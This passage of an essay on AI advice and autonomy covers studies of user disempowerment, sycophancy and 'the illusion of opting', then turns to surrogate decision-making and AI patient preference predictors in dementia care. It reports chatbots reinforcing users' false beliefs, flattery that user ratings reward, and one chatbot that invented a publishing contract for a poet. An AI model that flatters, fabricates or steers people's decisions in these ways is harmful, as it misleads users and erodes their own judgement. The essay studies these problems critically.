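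A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for each of the three types. For actions, a case was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. The most common severe rating was for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

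The models searched users' messages for signs that the potential had become real. In some conversations, people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then returned and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In another 0.048%, people adopted or acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories.

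Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, because a person may regret something without telling the chatbot, or never realise that anything went wrong. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs, for example, still held them. The method is even less likely to detect regret about major decisions. Someone can regret a text message within the hour, but Ana might regret emigrating only after several years, when she would have little reason to reopen the old conversation to say so.

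Regret is also imperfect evidence of bad advice, because a person can regret a good choice or be content with a bad one. But many of these users complained that the message hadn't sounded like them, which is a fault regardless of the outcome.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer approval. It also gives developers who train on such ratings the incentive described in the previous section. Sharma and colleagues point out that the higher ratings could also reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, which is not always a mistake.

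### When people welcome disagreement

People don't always prefer an adviser who agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated an adviser's recommendation from its reasons. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. After each dilemma, they chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In one illustration, a parent who cares most about family is deciding whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children.

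| What the adviser shares with the user | Example | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Keep the time, because being present is how you care for them | 31% |
| Decision only | Keep the time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Reasons only | Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for them | 40% |

The first two advisers were about equally popular, so when an adviser agreed with the user's decision, it made little difference whether it also agreed with their reasons. People seem to have liked hearing an argument for the other option that started from their own values. If Ana cared most about her father, such an adviser might tell her to move because her salary could pay for his care. She might not have thought of that, and it could be useful. But a skilled adviser could probably argue for either option from her values, so she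 should ask to hear both arguments.

This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but the two studies tested different kinds of disagreement. Cheng's participants were told that they had behaved badly, whereas Park's heard an argument for one option before anyone had decided, which may be easier to accept. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do, so some of those who chose the third adviser may already have wanted what it recommended.

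The participants then considered using the same three advisers for other tasks, such as apologising to someone or choosing between job candidates. They turned down all three 12% of the time when they would only consult an adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks involved the same six situations, but the drafting tasks involved different ones. None of the choices had real consequences, but they suggest that many people who would ask an AI for advice would not let it decide.

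### The appearance of choosing

Ji argues that people can lose control of a decision even when they make every choice themselves. Ji builds on Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person knowingly faces a real choice, and converting or drifting, in which they don't. Ji says AI can make people feel that they are opting while it moves them towards converting or drifting, and calls this the illusion of opting.

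In the version that resembles conversion, an AI system makes a future attractive, and the person adopts it before they have had a chance to question it. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to meet the agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the chatbot had invented the agent and the contract. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

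A person can drift into a major decision even if the AI tells them nothing false. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about salaries abroad, then has it improve her application, draft her acceptance and compare flats. She chooses at every step and may be pleased with each answer, but she might never consider whether to give up the right to return.

In the most serious cases in Sharma and colleagues' transcripts, people returned to Claude at one decision point after another, asked what to do and accepted the answer, which looks like drift. Such cases were rare, and the transcripts can't show whether these people would have thought harder without AI. People drifted into careers and countries long before chatbots existed. A chatbot could also interrupt drift, for instance by pointing out to Ana that her next step is final. None of the studies here measured whether AI makes drift more or less common overall.

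The well-being results from the British trial can't settle this either, because Ullmann-Margalit's distinction concerns how a person enters a new life. Ji accepts that a person may be happy in a life they drifted into and unhappy in one they chose. Someone who cares only about how lives turn out could therefore see little harm in the illusion. Ji would reply that people also need to be able to form, question and revise their own aims, and that they lose some of this ability if a system keeps choosing their aims for them.

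Ji makes three demands of AI systems and the institutions that use them:

1. *Existential honesty.* A system should admit when a decision concerns a future whose value nobody can know in advance. It should also state which values its recommendation assumes and which alternatives it makes harder to see.
2. *Ecological rationality.* Advice should fit the person's circumstances, including who else can advise them and how large a mistake they can afford.
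3. *Counterfactual reparation.* If AI guidance leads someone down a bad path, the institutions behind it should help repair the loss of the alternatives. They should keep records of the assumptions behind the advice, let people revisit decisions and offer second chances.

The first demand is the easiest to meet. A chatbot could tell Ana that her score of 100 for a successful move is a guess about a life she hasn't lived. Ji thinks a range of probabilities is not enough, because it can still imply that the value of each outcome is known.

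Anthropic's finding that some people have no professional to turn to supports the second demand. Advice to see a lawyer is of little use to someone who came to the chatbot because they couldn't afford one. But a chatbot needs a lot of information about Ana to fit its advice to her circumstances, and people in the British trial were more likely to follow a chatbot that had their personal details. That information could therefore also make her more likely to follow bad advice.

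The third demand is much harder to apply to an irreversible choice. No AI company can give Ana back her right to return. If she asked for compensation, someone would have to show that without the advice she would have stayed and been better off. Companies that feared such claims might stop their chatbots from discussing emigration at all, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask. As part of the same demand, Ji also wants systems to keep alternatives visible before people commit, which would help Ana more than any later remedy.

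### Norms for a good adviser

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't train an assistant to satisfy people's preferences, because those preferences change, conflict and sometimes leave options unranked. They propose training it instead to meet the standards that suit its role, as people expect of a good doctor or teacher. The assistant would still learn what Ana prefers and use that to advise her, but the standards would define good advice.

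They suggest several standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should not assume that it knows a person's preferences, or that a preference from one part of life applies in another. When a choice is hard, it should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It should recognise that a person's deeper values can matter more than their immediate requests, and let those values develop without manipulation. It should also respect other people, for example by refusing to help a user harm someone.

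The evidence on agreeable chatbots supports at least part of this proposal. People gave higher ratings to responses that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and they approved more of conversations that risked weakening their own judgement. An assistant that learned only from those reactions would learn to flatter. Anthropic's work on relationship advice is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, because a second copy of Claude graded the practice answers against a written statement of how Claude should behave rather than by users' approval.

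Good standards don't guarantee good advice, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for disempowerment higher. "Helpful" may be too vague to distinguish writing Ana's resignation letter from first asking whether she has decided to resign.

Training a chatbot to disagree with users who prefer agreement seems fairly easy to defend against the charge of paternalism. People who ask for advice usually want to learn something, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants described even the sycophantic AI as objective and fair. People who mistake flattery for an independent opinion haven't chosen to be flattered, and telling them the truth still leaves the decision with them.

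The standard of neutrality on hard choices is more open to this criticism. Suppose Ana has thought about the move for a year and asks the chatbot which option it would choose. If it replies that only she can decide, it withholds an opinion that a friend would probably give her. Someone also has to judge whether her choice is hard in the relevant sense, and a cautious company might classify every major decision as hard. Ji's concern for disadvantaged people carries a similar risk if designers conclude that these users aren't ready for a straight answer.

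It would be better to let Ana decide how much guidance she gets. If she asks for a recommendation, the chatbot could give one, along with the assumptions behind it and the strongest case for the other option. It should not tell her the move is safe just because she would like to hear that. This standard still limits users' choice, because some will want more reassurance than it allows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone with a stake in such standards, including users, should have a say in them. Claude's written standards, by contrast, come from Anthropic, the company that sells it.

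## Treatment decisions for patients who can no longer decide

Ana can tell a chatbot what she wants and ignore its advice if it sounds wrong. Suppose that her father has severe dementia and can no longer weigh his treatment options. He catches pneumonia, and his doctors ask Ana whether to give him antibiotics or keep him comfortable and let him die. All three assumptions behind preference-based decision support fail in his case. His illness may have changed what he wants, he never knew what living with dementia would be like, and death is irreversible. Families and doctors still have to decide for patients like him, and ethicists have worked out in detail how they might base these decisions on the patient's own preferences.

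### Substituted judgement

The most direct guide is an advance directive, a document in which a person states which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Most people never write one, and a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises. In those cases a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides. In many places the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody can tell what that is, the usual fallback is to choose what is in the patient's best interests.

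*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to decide, and the moral claim that this is the right decision because following it respects the autonomy the patient used to have.

The question is unclear because Ana's father wouldn't have severe dementia if he were able to decide. Ana has to imagine him as he was before, choosing treatment for the state he is in now. She also has to decide which of his traits to include. Suppose he had a morbid fear of needles and would have refused any drug given through a drip. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, argue that others shouldn't reproduce such a refusal, because the aim is treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which a phobia or a passing mood can override.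 That seems right about needles, but a surrogate could use the same argument to explain away a wish they dislike.

### How well relatives predict

The best-known evidence on surrogates comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), in which David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies. In these studies, researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations (for example, after months in a coma) and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than those the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

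Discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy in that review, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The median agreement among the results the paper lists is 71%, close to the older figure.

Relatives also tend to be too confident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over what their partners wanted, and compared their answers with what the partners said. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

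Even the 81% is lower than a stranger to the couples could have achieved. Almost 95% of the respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, so predicting that answer for everyone would have been right about 95% of the time. The partners were not that accurate on any question. Some of their errors may have come from answering "don't know", but relatives in hospitals often don't know either.

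### How long treatment wishes last

Even a correct report of what a patient wanted last year is useful only if the patient would still want it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Seriously ill patients changed their minds less than older adults without a serious illness.

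Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They examined 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two reviews counted changes. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, and they found more instability in studies that asked more often. Suppose a patient's wish never changes, but the patient gives the opposite answer in one interview out of ten because of a bad day. Two interviews would still show a change 18% of the time, and five interviews 41% of the time.

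But noise is unlikely to explain all the changes in patients' preferences. In some of the studies, patients were more likely to change their minds if they had recently been in hospital, felt hopeless or misunderstood how ill they were. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to shift towards aggressive treatment. If Ana's father had once asked for every possible treatment because he thought his dementia was curable, Ana would have good reason to give that request less weight.

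People also revise their opinions of conditions they have only imagined. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues, who asked older adults to rate several severe conditions, such as being unable to reason or communicate. For most of these conditions, between a quarter and a third of those who first rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death. If they had written their first opinion into a directive, doctors might have let them die in a condition they had come to consider better than death.

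Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance. This is good advice for patients who can still take part, but Ana's father can't, so Ana has to use whatever he said earlier.

### Preference predictors

Relatives predict patients' choices only moderately well, so a statistical rule might be as accurate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in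 the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than most.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted researchers to survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with certain characteristics was to want a particular treatment.

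Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed basing predictions on the individual instead. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a language model on text by or about one person, such as emails, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. If there was too little text, relatives could answer questions about the patient. Ana could then describe the pneumonia to the model and ask what her father would want.

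The personalised predictor would estimate three things:

1. which treatment the patient would want;
2. how the patient would want others to decide, such as how much say relatives should have;
3. how certain the patient would be, and how strongly they would feel about each of these preferences.

Nobody can fully check such a predictor, because the patients it is meant for can't confirm its answers. Earp and colleagues suggest testing it the way researchers have tested relatives' predictions, by asking people who can still make decisions what they would want in hypothetical situations. Researchers could also question people shortly before they lose the ability to decide, or after they regain it. But patients who recover are a select group, since those who died can't be asked, and they may have changed during the illness.

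### Tests of accuracy

The first predictor built with machine learning used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, one from information likely to be in medical records and one from richer data about the person's preferences. All three models were more accurate than the people's own partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

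This result reflects the weakness of relatives' guesses more than the strength of the predictor. Meier and colleagues studied Swiss couples from the same survey programme and found that about 63% of people wanted resuscitation, so a rule that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. The two samples aren't identical, but the best model seems to have improved on that rule by only seven or eight percentage points, using everything the researchers knew about each person.

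Language models have so far predicted medical choices about as well as surrogates do. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of people who had had cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After receiving 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53% with five sample answers, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 64% with ten. The researchers compared these results with published figures for surrogates and did not test any relatives.

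A team in Singapore is developing a personalised predictor that asks people about a series of medical scenarios and then suggests treatments for new scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size or comparison group, so the figure can't yet be compared with the 68% for relatives.

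Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their earlier answers, the model would be right only 68% of the time, the same as relatives in the 2006 review.

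Overall accuracy also doesn't tell Ana what to do, because the two mistakes aren't equally bad. Suppose she thinks letting her father die against his wishes would be three times as bad as treating him against them. If p is the probability that he would refuse antibiotics, treating him has an expected loss of p and withholding treatment has an expected loss of 3(1 − p). She should then withhold treatment only if p is above 75%. A predictor that estimates p at 70% but outputs only that he would refuse would lead her to the wrong choice. She needs the probability, and ideally her father's own view of which mistake would be worse.

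### Whose reasons, and whose data

The philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John objected to predicting patients' choices from other people's answers, however accurate the predictions. They argued that respecting patients' autonomy means deciding by the patients' own reasons. Most people of a patient's age and education might refuse antibiotics, but age and education wouldn't be the patient's reasons for refusing.

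Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection. They also point out that critics hold predictors to a higher standard than relatives. If Ana's father had told her that he never wanted to be kept alive with dementia, doctors would normally accept her report even if she didn't know his reasons. A model could also display evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would hate to live without being able to talk to his family. Ana could then judge how much weight to give it.

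The ethicist Marco Annoni makes the more basic objection that autonomy means more than getting what one prefers. Even a correct prediction is not a decision that Ana's father made. This is true, but it applies equally to Ana's own guess. It is therefore a reason to make weaker claims for substituted judgement in general, not to prefer relatives to predictors. The objection is weaker if the patient asked in advance for a predictor and chose what data it could use, because they made that decision themselves.

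Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor has no useful role. If a patient's emails and records contain statements about treatment, people should read those statements directly. If there are none, the model will fill the gap with patterns learned from other people, while still sounding like the patient. Fine-tuning also removes context, so the model can treat a joke from twenty years ago like a serious remark from last month. Marchegiani would use AI to find the patient's own statements and show them with their dates and sources, leaving relatives and doctors to interpret them.

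This seems the better default for an irreversible decision, because Ana could check a dated email far more easily than an answer from a model that imitates her father. But Marchegiani's argument leaves out cases in which many weak hints point the same way. Ana's father may never have mentioned antibiotics, but he may have turned down several operations, admired a friend who stopped treatment and complained about a brother's long decline. A model might combine such hints better than an exhausted daughter could. It would be sensible to show Ana the evidence first and then a prediction, with a clear warning if the prediction relies mostly on other people's data.

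Bias is a problem for either system. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain less information about what marginalised patients want. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order not to resuscitate, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such records can't easily distinguish a patient who wanted resuscitation from one who distrusted the doctor who raised the subject. Overall accuracy can also hide poor results for a minority. A predictor that is right 75% of the time for nine tenths of patients but only 50% for the rest is still right 72.5% of the time overall. Relatives are biased too, often towards their own preferences, but developers can at least measure a predictor's errors in each group before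 hospitals use it.

People who have made these decisions seem open to using a tool that predicts the patient's preferences, if they keep control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of such a tool. They thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so an accurate account of the patient's earlier wishes would not have settled their decisions.

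### The dispute over dementia

Those five surrogates were close to one side of a philosophical dispute over what to do when a patient's earlier wishes conflict with their present interests. The dispute centres on Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She enjoyed painting, music and peanut butter sandwiches, and opened her mystery novel at a different place each day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's.

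Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying food or music, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes their life as a whole good or bad. Margo still has experiential interests, and treatment would serve them. But Dworkin held that she can no longer form views about her life as a whole, so the critical interests she had before her illness still stand. If she thought that spending the end of her life with dementia would spoil it, treating her would make her life worse by her own standards. He also thought autonomy was valuable because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Margo has lost this ability, so in his view her present wishes can't cancel the directive.

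The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should treat Margo. People who write directives usually know little about dementia and may wrongly expect it to be miserable. Patients who can still decide may change their minds when they learn more, but Margo can't revise her directive. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin thought about giving their lives a coherent story. She argued that a policy of letting Margo die while she is enjoying herself gives up a patient who can still benefit from care for the sake of opinions she no longer holds.

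Dresser's first point would lose its force if the earlier Margo had cared for a parent with Alzheimer's and knew what to expect. Dresser and Dworkin would still disagree about whether values a person can no longer hold continue to determine what is good for them. Dresser's position seems stronger when the patient is plainly content and the directive rests on fear of suffering, and Dworkin's when the directive expresses a conviction, unrelated to suffering, that the person lived by for decades.

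In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption behind Dworkin's argument. She argued that many people well into Alzheimer's can still value things, meaning that they think them right or worthwhile, even if they can't plan how to achieve them. If Ana's father insists that he must be kind to the other residents of his care home, he is expressing a value and not just enjoying himself, so Ana has reason to respect it as well as his past values.

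In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia, relying on a directive she had written earlier. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and when she tried to get up, her relatives held her down. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may, under strict conditions, act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who can no longer confirm it.

Training a predictor on past statements builds in Dworkin's position, even if its developers didn't intend to take one. The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose estimates the preferences a patient held when last autonomous. It could predict in detail what Ana's father would have thought of his present life, but his emails contain nothing about how he feels now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a related distinction between predicting someone's present preferences about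 a future illness and predicting the preferences of the future person.

The usual tests of accuracy build in the same choice. Suppose 100 healthy people say they would refuse antibiotics if they had severe dementia, and 30 of them would be content with their lives once they had it. A predictor that reports a refusal for all 100 would score 100%. By Dresser's standard, following its predictions would wrong at least those 30 people. More emails wouldn't correct this, because the predictor is already right about what its developers built it to predict.

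Earp and colleagues say that doctors should, where possible, ask incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, because these are clues to their earlier wishes and perhaps matter in themselves. A decision aid could go further and report separately what the patient would have chosen and, from carers' observations, how the patient is now. If both favoured treatment, Ana would have an easy decision. If they conflicted, she could see that she was choosing between her father's earlier and present selves, which a single recommendation would hide.

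### Directives for temporary illness

The conflict is easier to resolve if the patient will recover. Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in advance but asks for one while temporarily deranged. Dworkin thought doctors should follow the earlier refusal if the man would be appalled, once he recovered, that they had given him blood. A Witness who asked for blood while able to decide should get it.

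Similar reasoning underlies psychiatric self-binding directives, which are used for illnesses that come and go. Someone with bipolar disorder might know from experience that in a manic episode they spend their savings, stop taking their medication and refuse help. While well, they can write a directive telling doctors to admit and treat them as soon as agreed signs of mania appear, even if they object then. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 565 people with bipolar disorder gave written answers, and 82% of them favoured the directives, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

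These directives have two advantages over Margo's. The people who write them have usually been through the illness before, so they aren't guessing what it is like. They also recover, and can then withdraw or rewrite the directive if treatment turned out worse than they expected. A person with dementia can't draw on an earlier episode of the illness when writing a directive, or recover and revise it afterward.

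Self-binding still carries serious risks. A person may change their mind for good reasons, such as a drug's severe side effects, and a doctor who relies on the directive may treat the objection as a symptom. It is also hard to decide when the directive should take effect, because treatment does the most good early, when the person may still be able to decide. A careful directive can name specific warning signs, require a second doctor to confirm them and expire unless the person renews it.

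Predictors would also be easier to test with these patients than with Ana's father, because researchers could record a prediction during an episode and ask the patient about it after recovery. The answer would be imperfect evidence, since patients may come to approve of treatment they couldn't avoid, but they could at least report that the prediction was wrong.
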